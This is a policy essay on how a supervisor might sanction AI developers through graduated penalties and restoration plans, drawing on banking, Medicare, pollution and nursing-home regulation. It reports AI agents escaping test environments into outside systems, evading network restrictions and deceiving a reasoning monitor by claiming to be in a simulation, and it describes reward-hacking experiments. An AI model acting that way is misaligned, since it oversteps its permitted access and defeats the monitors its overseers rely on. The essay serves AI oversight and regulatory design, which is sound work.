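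Open weights are a different problem because a developer cannot recall them after publication. Anyone can keep a copy, change it and remove its safeguards. In Europe an open licence does not exempt a developer from the duties on models with systemic risk, according to Arab48, but enforcing those duties cannot recover the copies.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the supervisor could still block the developer's next model and charge the developer for the breach, but it could no longer limit who uses the published one. It therefore has to act before publication. It could prohibit a developer in any breach category from publishing weights, even for a model that the developer may still sell through its own servers. It could also require developers to run every new model on their own servers for several months before publishing its weights, so that serious faults appear while they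 can still switch it off.

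## Mandatory remediation

The supervisor of an AI backstop could require a developer to fix the cause of a breach, which restricting its model does not do. The developer would submit a safety restoration plan, modelled on the capital restoration plan that a weak bank must submit, with deadlines for returning to compliance. The supervisor would have to approve the plan.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this idea. It studies seven US security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power and health care, and presents three designs for AI developers. All three include corrective action plans. The strictest, which Congress would have to create, adds graduated penalties and the power to suspend operations. The three designs enforce security standards and do not involve insurance.

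### What the plan would contain

A bank's plan is mostly about money. But if a bank has to submit one because supervisors reclassified it for unsafe practices, the plan must also describe how the bank will correct those practices, according to the FDIC's applications manual. The last column below is an invented equivalent for AI.

| Part of the plan | Bank | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the breach | Required only after a reclassification | What failed in the developer's systems, and why the model acted as it did |
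| Dated measures | Capital targets for each year, with interim levels | Each repair, with its deadline and the manager responsible |
| Interim limits | Limits on growth and dividends | Limits on the model's tools, users and internet access |
| Proof of completion | Capital ratios | Tests and log checks by independent inspectors |
| Guarantor | Every company that controls the bank | A parent company, or an insurer that issues a bond |
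| Rejected or missed plan | Sanctions for the next category | A bar on new releases and a payment from the bond, then sanctions for the next category after 30 days |

The FDIC can tell a bank to start on the acceptable parts of its plan while officials consider the rest, though it rarely does. This should be normal practice for AI developers, because a developer can close a gap in its network within days but may need months to explain why a model exploited it.

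The developer's guarantor would be an insurer that issues a bond. Unlike a bank's parent company, which can change how the bank is run, the insurer could only inspect the developer before issuing the bond and charge more if the developer looked careless. If the developer missed a deadline, the insurer would pay the supervisor and then recover the money from the developer.

### One break-in, from March to October

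Suppose the hypothetical developer is testing an agent internally. On March 1 the agent finds a misconfigured network connection and uses it to enter a supplier's computers. The developer's security staff discover this on March 4, which puts the developer in breach category 3. An insurer has issued a $500 million bond.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 4 | The developer must cut the model off from the internet and let it run code only under monitoring |
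| March 7 | The incident report is due |
| March 11 | The developer shows inspectors that it has regained control, and submits its containment measures |
| March 18 | The supervisor approves those measures, and work begins |
| April 18 | The full restoration plan is due, 45 days after the discovery |
| May 18 | The supervisor approves the plan |
| June 15 | All repairs are due, but inspectors find that the new monitoring does not cover a contractor's computers |
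| July 6 | The contractor's computers pass a second inspection, and a 90-day trial begins |
| October 4 | The trial ends without another violation, and the supervisor lifts the limits |

If the developer could not show on March 11 that it had regained control, it would move to category 4. Missing the June 15 deadline costs it $100 million from the bond and bars it from new releases for three weeks. If it had planned to launch a product worth $500 million a month that day, the delay costs it another $350 million. It finishes the repair within 30 days, so it avoids the next category's sanctions.

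The developer's April plan names two causes. One is the faulty connection, which the developer has fixed. The other is that the agent kept going after seeing signs that it had left the test, and the developer cannot fully explain why. The supervisor approves the plan anyway because the other measures would contain the agent if it tried again.

### Monitoring in place of exclusion

US health officials already use monitoring as an alternative to expulsion. If a hospital, doctor or drug maker defrauds Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, the health department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) can exclude it from federal health programmes. OIG often accepts a corporate integrity agreement instead. The company typically settles the case without admitting liability and stays in the programmes in return for monitoring that usually lasts five years, according to OIG's *Corporate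 Integrity Agreements*.

The company must hire a compliance officer, train its staff, set up a confidential channel for complaints and report any overpayments it finds. It must also hire an independent organization to review its work every year. HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement FAQ* explains that a review of a company's bills starts with a sample of 50 items. At a pain clinic in Georgia, the reviewer found errors in 28% of the first sample and 38% of a larger one, which implied that the government had overpaid the clinic by about $240,000.

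A company that fails to perform a duty owes a penalty set in the agreement. HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement Enforcement* lists 31 penalties that companies or doctors paid between 2013 and 2019. Sixteen were $20,000 or less, and the largest, paid by Kindred Healthcare, was $3.07 million. A Florida doctor paid $20,000 for a report that was 61 days late, or about $330 a day. Daily penalties for separate failures can run at the same time, so a company that ignores several duties can soon owe much more.

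The OIG can exclude the company if it commits a serious breach and does not correct it. The table shows four cases, with time counted from the first demand for a penalty.

| Excluded | Main failure | Penalty demanded | Time to exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gainesville Pain Management | Did not return overpayments | $34,000 | Under 4 months |
| Tri-County Ambulance | Did not submit its annual report | $25,000 | Under 5 months |
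| Charter Home Health | Did not submit its annual report | $280,500 | 5 months |
| The Egbujors, in the Friendship Home Health case | Did not return overpayments | $1,322,500 | 26 months |

The last case took longer because Friendship appealed twice, and the HHS Departmental Appeals Board upheld the penalty in June 2020. The OIG completed six exclusions in all, each after a failure to pay a penalty or return an overpayment. It also gave notice of exclusion to a dental management company for many breaches, including false certifications and failures to report quality-of-care problems.

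Some companies broke their agreements repeatedly and stayed in the programmes. The Florida doctor paid three penalties in ten months and a nursing home operator paid two in just over two months, but neither appears among the exclusions.

In the best-known large case, Pfizer paid $2.3 billion in 2009 to settle criminal and civil claims over its marketing of the painkiller Bextra and other drugs, and signed a five-year integrity agreement. It had already signed one in 2004, after a case over the epilepsy drug Neurontin. The government did not exclude the parent company from federal health programs either time.

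Integrity agreements therefore show that officials can monitor a company for years and expel a small one that stops cooperating. They are weaker evidence that monitoring reforms a large company. The OIG's list contains only the breaches it caught, so it cannot show how many companies improved. A large AI developer could also easily pay penalties of this size, so the supervisor could not wait for a missed payment before imposing a harsher sanction.

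Personal sanctions might have more effect. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns that executives who fail to oversee an integrity agreement risk being excluded themselves (*HHS-OIG Flexes Enforcement Muscle on Corporate Integrity Agreements*, 2026). The firm was discussing a $32 million settlement with Oglethorpe, which runs psychiatric hospitals.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed in 2026

Both companies carried out large repairs in 2026 without a supervisor to approve them. Anthropic concluded in August that its cybersecurity tests had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when they needed several. It built a monitor that can block a model's attempt to escape a test, end the task and alert a person. Outside testers using models with reduced safeguards must now run them without internet access by default. Before a test, they should have the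 model try to escape under close supervision and check that the task has a solution, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for an answer outside the limits.

Anthropic had also used something like a restoration plan before it discovered the break-ins. In the spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. But Anthropic later acknowledged that the effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, where the break-ins happened. Teams could therefore meet every criterion while the most serious problem remained.

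Anthropic's human reviewers also sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms. Separately, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million contractor chats over 11 months, from May 2025 until April 2026. An inspector checking a completed repair would need to know whether a safeguard works and where it is running.

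After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided which types of work could resume. On August 18 it announced new requirements for isolating models and networks, designed so that a single compromise would not give a model internet access. Many jobs involving its Astra model stayed on hold until they met the requirements, and safety research had priority for moving to the new systems.

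Thirty-three days later, in the September incident, a research model got round its network restrictions. The incident shows why a supervisor should not treat an announced repair as complete. OpenAI had said in August that it was still introducing the requirements, so the finished system might still have worked. By November, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI had built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

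Outsiders could verify little of this. Anthropic published the full record of its most serious break-in, but the figures on engineers, exit criteria and training environments are self-reported. OpenAI told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, The Straits Times reports, but there was no public list to check. California's attorney general alleged in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

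### Safety cases and embedded evaluators

Other dangerous industries often require a company to argue that its system is safe before proceeding. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it would be difficult to match the rigor of those used in aviation or nuclear power.

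Under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and use their own models to attack the systems that contain those models. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not later use, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that any one of several senior managers could veto a training run, and that performance reviews for the managers responsible for training would include safety. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time.

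A backstop supervisor could adopt much of this. It could require the developer to prove with a safety case that its restoration plan had worked, and it could hold its own veto. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. But OpenAI both writes the safety case and decides whether it is good enough.

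In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with the same kind of access as employees. OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of the pledge.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developer. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will examine the company's alignment tests for six weeks, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. The evaluators cannot read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to.

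OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI argued that these terms make it easy for the company to hide information. They have an obvious grievance, but they also worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

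Anthropic gave METR broader terms for its investigation of the company's break-ins. METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it.

Mowshowitz also points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety rules. A restoration plan depends on that check, so the supervisor would need inspectors to carry it out. The inspectors would need a legal right of access that the developer could not narrow by negotiation.

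### When no cure is known

The undercapitalized bank in the earlier example could have corrected its shortfall in July by selling $20 million of new shares, even if its managers did not understand why its loans had failed. An AI developer may not know how to make a model behave safely, however much money it has.

Anthropic changed its explanation of the break-ins as it learned more. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had reasoned that they were in a simulation. A fuller assessment in September found that the models had dismissed strong evidence that they were not, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The assessment also described a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic's first search had missed. All four happened in misconfigured tests built by the same outside company, but four different models had exploited the error.

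Anthropic found no single root cause of the faulty reasoning, but it did find promising evidence about one contributor. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments where it could win rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems much more than Anthropic's public models did. This result supports repairing training environments, though Anthropic does not claim that cheating explains all of the behaviour.

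In a simulated version of the most serious break-in, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Whenever the newer models took such an action, they had first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result doesn't show how they would behave on the real internet.

A developer can also train a model until it passes a particular test without removing the underlying fault. If an unrepaired model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a developer that tests ten unsuccessful repairs has about a 40% chance of getting at least one pass. To prevent this, inspectors should use tests that the developer has not seen and count every attempt. Even a real improvement may not last. In a separate experiment on automated alignment fixes, Anthropic did not test whether the gains survived extensive further training.

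When the cause remains unknown, the supervisor should require containment that works even if the model still misbehaves. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the break-ins. But another kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. A containment plan should therefore combine monitoring with limits on what the model can reach, and those limits may have to remain as long as the developer uses the model.

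The developer could instead retire the model. That is more practical than closing a bank, because the developer may have a replacement ready in a few months. But a replacement trained the same way could have the same fault, so the restoration plan should cover the developer's training and testing as well as the model in the original incident.

### How much proof, and how soon

Replaying an old failure is a useful first test of a repair, though it can't show that the model won't fail in new ways. After a model built for long tasks took unwanted actions inside OpenAI in 2026, the company paused access to it and developed new monitoring. It then repeated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only low-severity ones.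 OpenAI then restored limited access.

Inspectors would also need a large number of clean runs to show that a rare fault had become rarer. If a model completes n independent runs without a violation, they can be 95% confident that its true violation rate is below about:

3 ÷ n

A clean sample of 50 runs, the size of the first sample in a Medicare review, would show only that the failure rate was below about 6%. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 test records and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Showing that a repaired model had a lower rate would take about 70,500 clean runs. The runs in the four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each. If the new runs took as long and the developer could do 1,000 at a time, the test would take between 29 and 100 days. The test would also have to resemble real use closely enough for the result to matter.

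A supervisor should lift a restriction only when inspectors have tried and failed to break the containment, the known failures no longer recur when replayed, and the developer has completed a trial period under independent monitoring. The supervisor should not require proof that the model is safe in every situation, because no developer could provide it. If the developer still cannot explain why the model misbehaved, the supervisor should keep the limits on that model's tools and internet access after lifting the other restrictions.

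PCA gives a bank 45 days to write its plan and the supervisor 60 days to judge it. If an AI developer normally replaced its models every four months and this process took all 105 days, the developer might replace the model about two weeks after the plan was approved. Experience in 2026 suggests setting different deadlines for different tasks.

| Task | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a model | OpenAI's Control Room | 35 seconds after the instruction |
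| Repair and test containment | OpenAI's September pause | 11 days |
| Overhaul training environments | Anthropic's freeze from April | About a month |
| Investigate an incident from outside | METR's work at Anthropic | At least 8 weeks planned |
| Assess whether models could work against the developer | Apollo's work at OpenAI | 4 months planned |
| Monitor whether a company keeps its promises | Integrity agreements | Usually 5 years |

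Containment should be due within days, but the 45-day deadline is reasonable for the rest of the plan. Counted from Anthropic's first disclosure on July 30, it would have expired on September 13, around the time the company published its fuller assessment. Sixty days is too long for the supervisor to decide when the developer may be about to release another model, so the invented plan allows 30. PCA's 90 days for closing a failing bank would work better as a minimum trial length than as a deadline for fixing the model.

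Releasing a new model should not restart these deadlines or end the plan. The developer would have to put the new model through the same tests and keep it under the same controls before giving it access to outside systems. After the trial, inspectors could keep checking until a year had passed and the developer had made at least two major releases, much as a parent company's guarantee under PCA outlasts the bank's recovery.

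OpenAI's leaders have proposed requiring developers to prove their safeguards adequate each time a model is about to cross a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They did not say how to enforce this. They would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but the figures OpenAI has published come from its own internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. A backstop could require the same proof before lifting a sanction, with the supervisor choosing the tests and independent inspectors running them.

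## Whether gradual sanctions are more credible than expulsion

A sanction deters a developer only if the developer expects the supervisor to use it. Governments often hold back their harshest sanctions because expelling a firm that has broken the rules would hurt the public too. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the best policy to announce is no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes. Smaller sanctions do the public less harm, so a ladder of them avoids part of this problem, though it can fail in other ways.

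### Why a regulator may not carry out its threat

*A Positive Analysis of Bank Closure* (Mailath and Mester, 1994) analyses the problem as a game between one bank and its regulator. *Economics of Banking* (2023), a set of lecture slides, gives a simple version. A bank takes deposits and lends them out twice, choosing a safe or a risky loan each time. The regulator sees the first choice and decides whether to close the bank before the second. The regulator must repay depositors if the bank cannot, and closing the bank has a further cost.

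In this invented example, the bank takes $100 million of deposits each time. A safe loan earns $2 million. A risky loan has a 60% chance of earning $20 million and a 40% chance of losing everything. The table shows what the regulator expects to pay after the bank has made one risky loan and wants to make another.

| Cost of closing the bank | If the regulator closes it now | If the regulator leaves it open | What the bank does, knowing this |
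|---|---|---|---|
| $70 million | $110 million | $115 million | Makes a safe loan first |
| $90 million | $130 million | $128 million | Makes two risky loans |

If the regulator closes the bank now, it is certain to pay the closing cost, but if it waits, it pays that cost only if the bank fails. When closing costs $90 million, waiting is slightly cheaper, so the bank can gamble twice without fear of being closed. If the regulator could bind itself to close the bank anyway, the bank would make a safe loan first. The regulator's expected cost would then fall from $128 million to about $75 million, and it would never have to carry out its threat.

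Closing an AI developer would harm the hospitals, businesses and government agencies that use its models. That harm grows with the number of customers, so a threat of expulsion is least believable against the largest developers.

The threat of expulsion is weaker still when several firms are in trouble at once. *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) models a regulator that can sell a failed bank to a healthy one. If many banks fail together, the healthy ones cannot afford to buy them all, and outside investors would run them less well. Rescuing some of the banks may then be the cheapest option. Banks that expect a rescue have a reason to make the same investments, so that they will fail together.

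Small banks have more reason to imitate large banks than the reverse, because a large bank can hope to buy a small one that fails, but a small bank can rarely hope to buy a large one. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite an earlier study which found that US regional banks followed 24 large banks into lending to developing countries before the 1982 debt crisis. That fits the theory, although small banks may also copy large ones because they think large banks know more.

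If a backstop had expelled both OpenAI and Anthropic over their incidents in the summer of 2026, the industry pool would have lost two of its main contributors, and the companies' customers would have had few comparable models to switch to. A developer that foresaw that expelling both would be this disruptive might feel safer copying a rival's risky practice than avoiding it.

In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, the regulator can rescue a bank rather than close it, but take much of the owners' stake so that they gain little from the rescue. This works only if the owners keep enough of their stake to care how well the bank does. Within that limit, a lesser sanction deters better than closure because the regulator is willing to use it.

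### How often the FDIC ends deposit insurance

Bank supervisors already have a sanction much like expulsion from a backstop. The FDIC can end a bank's deposit insurance if the bank is in an unsafe condition, follows unsafe practices or breaks a law or order. The FDIC's *Termination of Federal Deposit Insurance* (2022), a chapter of its enforcement manual, calls this a "drastic remedy seldom applied" since PCA began. Most banks must have deposit insurance, so a bank that loses it will probably have to close.

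The FDIC did not end any bank's insurance against the bank's will from 2022 through 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. It began 375 enforcement actions of all kinds in those years. Banks may still take the threat seriously, since a perfectly effective threat would also go unused. But the manual supports a simpler explanation, that the FDIC has better tools. It generally ends insurance only after other remedies have failed, and in some circumstances it can itself take over a bank.

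The procedure also shows how to make expulsion less harmful. The FDIC first gives the bank's main supervisor 30 days' notice, then issues a formal notice and sets a hearing. Even after a final order, insurance continues for six months to two years, and the bank has to tell its depositors. An AI backstop could likewise keep covering victims for a period after expelling a developer. Expulsion would then harm the public less, so the supervisor would be more willing to use it.

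### The case for starting small

A second argument for gradual sanctions would hold even if a government always carried out its threats. George Stigler argued in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970) that if a small offence carries as severe a penalty as a large one, an offender who has committed the first has no reason to avoid the second. Economists call the extra penalty for a worse offence marginal deterrence.

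Suppose the supervisor expels developers for any breach and is certain to notice that one has missed its $5 million audit. That developer may as well skip its safety test too and gain $1 billion, because the supervisor cannot expel it twice. Now suppose the penalties are instead $10 million for missing the audit and $3 billion for skipping the test. If the supervisor has a 50% chance of detecting a skipped test, skipping it would cost the developer another $1.5 billion on average. That is more than the $1 billion gain, so the developer still has a reason to run the test.

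The drawback of this approach is that small offences receive relatively light penalties. A supervisor that wants a large gap between the lowest and highest penalties but cannot raise the highest has to lower the others. Some developers will then decide that filing a report late is worth the charge.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made a broader case for gradual sanctions in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They drew a regulator's powers as a pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base because regulators use it most. Above it are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and licence revocation. The regulator starts near the bottom, moves up if the firm does not cooperate and moves back down if it does. They argued that a regulator with only a drastic sanction will often find it politically impossible to use, and that firms will know this. They also argued that persuasion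 works better when firms can see that harsher sanctions may follow.

Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid leaves most decisions to the regulator's judgment, whereas PCA fixes many of them in advance. The pyramid suits firms that mostly want to comply and breaches that do limited harm. It works much less well for a developer that has lost control of a dangerous model, because the first breach could be catastrophic. An AI ladder should therefore let a serious event move a developer straight to a high step, as PCA does when a bank's capital collapses within one quarter.

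### When leniency is the better policy

Prompt sanctions are not always best, even in theory. Kocherlakota and Shim (2005), in *Forbearance and prompt corrective action*, model borrowers who pledge property, such as a house, as security for bank loans. If property values collapse, banks can no longer recover their loans in full, even though the businesses they lent to may be sound. The regulator can liquidate the loans at once or let the banks continue at taxpayers' risk.

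The right choice depends on how likely the collapse seemed beforehand. In an invented example that follows Kocherlakota and Shim's reasoning, taxpayers collect $10 billion in premiums if values hold up but pay $90 billion if they collapse. Taxpayers break even if the chance of a collapse is 10%. Below that, premiums can pay for full insurance, and the regulator can let sound projects finish. Above it, taxpayers lose money on average, so the regulator has to liquidate some projects to limit their losses.

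The banks in their model suffer bad luck and have broken no rule. The model therefore supports leniency if an unforeseeable flaw in widely used software puts every developer out of compliance at once, but it gives no reason to excuse a developer for skipping a test. It also conflicts with Acharya and Yorulmazer's warning that leniency whenever many firms fail together encourages them to take the same risks. The supervisor could reconcile the two by suspending a sanction only if the developers could not have prevented the failure, however many it affected.

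Kocherlakota and Shim also describe a 2004 model by Shim in which the best policy is to close an undercapitalized bank with some probability rather than always. An uncertain threat can therefore work if the chance of the penalty is high enough given its size.

### Expulsion against a release freeze

How high that chance must be is easy to work out. A sanction deters the hypothetical developer from skipping its safety test if:

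G ≤ d × q × L

G is the $1 billion gain and d is the 50% chance of detection, as in the break-even calculation for surcharges. L is what the sanction costs the developer, and q is the chance that the supervisor imposes it after finding the breach.

Suppose expulsion would cost the developer $20 billion, or four months' revenue. The threat deters the breach if the developer thinks the supervisor is at least 10% likely to expel it. A freeze on new releases costs $500 million a month. If the developer thinks a freeze is 60% likely, the freeze must last almost seven months to deter the breach equally.

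| Chance the supervisor acts after finding the breach | Smallest penalty that deters | The same penalty as a release freeze |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $40 billion | 80 months |
| 10% | $20 billion | 40 months |
| 30% | $6.7 billion | 13 months |
| 60% | $3.3 billion | Almost 7 months |
| 100% | $2 billion | 4 months |

Which sanction deters better depends on how likely the developer thinks expulsion is. If it puts the chance at 15%, expulsion deters it better than a seven-month freeze would. At 2%, its expected loss from expulsion is only $200 million, a fifth of what it gains from the breach. A government might well expel a start-up with few customers, but it would be far more reluctant to expel a developer whose models run in its own agencies.

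The $20 billion estimate also assumes that expulsion shuts the developer down for months. If the developer could keep operating without cover, expulsion might cost it much less. At a cost of $1.5 billion, expulsion would not deter this breach even if the developer were certain to be expelled.

A ladder can combine the two sanctions. A four-month freeze that is 60% likely and an expulsion that is 4% likely would each be too weak alone, but together they would cost the developer $1 billion on average, which just cancels its gain. A ladder can therefore work even if the developer thinks expulsion is unlikely, as long as the lower steps have a real cost.

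### Escalating penalties for air pollution

The best measurement of what escalation adds comes from US air pollution law. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and state agencies treat a factory or power plant more severely if it has a record of serious or repeated violations. They can label the worst offenders "high priority violators", which face more inspections and higher fines until they correct every violation.

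*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimated the effects of this policy using data on 107,705 plants in seven polluting sectors from 2007 to 2013.

| Plant's status | Chance of inspection each quarter | Average fine per quarter | Share of quarters with an investment in pollution control |
|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 | Not counted |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 | 4.9% |
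| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 | 17.5% |

One Texas oil refinery shows how a plant moves between these levels. In 2011 workers closed a valve that should have stayed open, and the resulting leak made the refinery a high priority violator. The next year it was fined twice as much for a small release as it had been for similar ones before. It made two investments in pollution control and returned to ordinary scrutiny in 2013.

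The worst offenders may have been the plants with the most to fix, so we cannot tell from the averages alone that escalation works. Blundell and colleagues built a model in which each plant weighs the cost of investing against the inspections and fines it expects if it does not. They estimated those costs from what plants did, then simulated other policies. If every violator faced the same fine, whatever its status, and total fines stayed the same, damage from pollution would rise by 164%. Keeping the damage unchanged under that policy would require 519% more in fines.

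An earlier version of the paper also estimated that the high priority violator label was itself as bad for a typical plant as a $10,900 fine every quarter, perhaps because it harmed relations with neighbours. Making fines rise even more steeply would have had little further effect.

Large fines would also have worked. In the earlier version's simulations, charging every plant the full cost of its pollution cut the damage by about 13%, but it raised the average fine from about $300 a quarter to almost $55,000. Escalation is valuable when a regulator finds it hard to impose penalties, as the EPA does because of bankruptcy law, legal caps and political pressure. The EPA avoids driving plants out of business over small violations, yet its escalating penalties still changed their behaviour. This suggests that gradual sanctions can work without regular use of a final sanction that closes the firm.

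The study is limited as evidence for AI because its results come from a model rather than an experiment and assume that plants judged the regulator's behaviour correctly. Blundell and colleagues also compared escalating fines with equal fines and did not test expulsion. The EPA monitored thousands of plants with frequent minor violations, so each plant could learn from what happened to others. A backstop would cover a handful of developers, who would have few breaches to learn from.

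### Nursing homes after 1987

US nursing homes offer a closer comparison, because their regulators once relied on a form of expulsion. Medicare and Medicaid, its counterpart for poorer Americans, pay for much of the care in these homes. Before 1987, the main penalty for poor care was to remove a home from the programmes. Officials seldom did so, because closing a home forces frail residents to move. Homes also learned to correct problems just long enough to stay in the programmes.

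In 1986 the Institute of Medicine, a national advisory body, recommended sanctions short of terminating a nursing home's public funding. Congress added them the following year. The law allowed officials to fine a home, refuse to pay for new residents, dictate how it must correct its faults, or install a temporary manager. The regulations did not take effect until 1995.

Congress also requires the government to stop paying for new residents if a nursing home has not returned to compliance within three months of the inspection that found the problem. If the home still has not complied after six months, the government must end its participation. If residents are in immediate danger, officials have 23 days to remove the danger or end the home's participation, and they can install a temporary manager in the meantime.

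Sanctions on nursing homes had disappointing results. GAO reported in 1999 that more than a quarter of homes had serious deficiencies and that about 40% of those had them repeatedly. *Nursing Homes* (2007) reviewed 63 homes with a history of serious problems in four states. About half moved in and out of compliance more than once between 2000 and 2005, harming residents even after officials imposed sanctions. Fines were typically a few hundred dollars a day, although the law allowed up to $3,000 a day for problems short of immediate danger. Officials also failed to impose some immediate sanctions that their own policy required.

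GAO chose the 63 homes because of their bad records, so the review does not show how the sanctions affected ordinary homes. It does show that homes could avoid the three- and six-month deadlines, which apply to a single spell of non-compliance. A home that made a quick repair could start again from the lowest sanction after its next failure. An AI ladder would have the same fault if a developer could leave a category by fixing one broken control. The illustrative categories of breach guard against this by counting repeat incidents and keeping a developer in its category until an inspector confirms the repair.

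### How a developer could wait out a ladder

Nursing homes could treat small fines as a cost of doing business, and a rich developer could do the same. Suppose a continuing breach earns a developer $500 million a month. The supervisor charges it $100 million in the first month and raises the charge by $100 million each month. The charge doesn't exceed the monthly gain until the sixth month. A developer that stops after five months has earned $2.5 billion and paid $1.5 billion, so it keeps $1 billion.

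Raising sanctions gradually can therefore encourage a developer to break the rules for a while. The supervisor could avoid this by charging more than the developer's monthly gain from the start, or by reclaiming that gain before lifting the sanctions. A slow increase is safe only for breaches that earn the developer little, such as filing a report late.

Supervisors may also stop partway, because each step gives them another decision to put off, while expulsion alone requires only one. If a persistent offender has to pass three steps and the supervisor is 80% likely to take each, the chance of reaching expulsion is 51%. At 46% per step, the chance is about 10%, just enough for a $20 billion expulsion to deter the $1 billion breach. The supervisors of the two large banks that failed in 2023 had many intermediate steps available but were still preparing or considering them when the banks collapsed.

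This is the strongest reason to make some steps mandatory, with deadlines. But gradual sanctions may still do more than a single threat of expulsion, even if the supervisor is hesitant. The Wells Fargo asset cap and the integrity agreements for health companies stayed in force for years, and in both cases officials would have found it hard to shut down the largest firms involved.

If joining the backstop is voluntary, a developer might also leave, so the supervisor could not impose any sanction that costs the developer more than the public cover is worth to it. A seven-month freeze, for example, costs the hypothetical developer $3.5 billion. If the cover is worth $1 billion to it, the developer will give up the cover and release its model.

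According to the FDIC's manual, national banks and state banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System cannot escape in this way, because they may not simply choose to give up deposit insurance. Mitch and colleagues see a similar difference among their designs for AI security. They did not measure compliance, but they judge it most likely under a compulsory regime and only moderately likely under one for developers that choose to sell to the federal government, because strict rules could deter developers from joining. A backstop whose sanctions escalate to severe ones would still need compulsory membership, or restrictions that continued to apply after a developer left.

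### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Most banks under PCA are small enough to fail without alarming a government, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were not. The two companies buy home loans from lenders and guarantee investors against losses on them, and by 2008 they owned or guaranteed more than $5 trillion of US mortgages. In 1992 Congress had given them their own regulator and a system of escalating sanctions modelled on PCA, with four capital categories instead of five.

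The current law gives the regulator somewhat more power at the upper steps than bank supervisors have. Under the U.S. Code's *Supervisory actions applicable to significantly undercapitalized regulated entities*, the steps for a company in the third category are much like PCA's. But unlike a bank supervisor, the regulator may move the company to the lowest category, whatever its capital, if the company does not submit an acceptable restoration plan or make reasonable efforts to carry it out.

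Graduated sanctions did almost nothing in the crisis. On July 10, 2008, James Lockhart, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, described both companies as adequately capitalized, the top category. On September 6 his agency took control of them as conservator, with the consent of their boards, although they had not first passed through the lower categories. The agency did not classify them as undercapitalized as of the end of June until October, and it had to use its discretion to do so because their reported capital still met the formal minimums.

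Those minimums were very low. The companies needed capital of 2.5% of the assets on their balance sheets, but only 0.45% of the mortgages they guaranteed for other investors. A guarantee on $1 trillion of mortgages required $4.5 billion in capital. The reported figures also depended on how the companies valued their own losses, as banks' figures do.

The government was willing to act against two dominant firms. It replaced both chief executives, stopped dividends to ordinary shareholders and took the right to buy almost 80% of each company's shares. But it protected the companies' lenders, and the Treasury eventually put in about $190 billion. The government acted suddenly and late, using powers outside the system of escalating sanctions, after the measures meant to give early warning had failed to do so.

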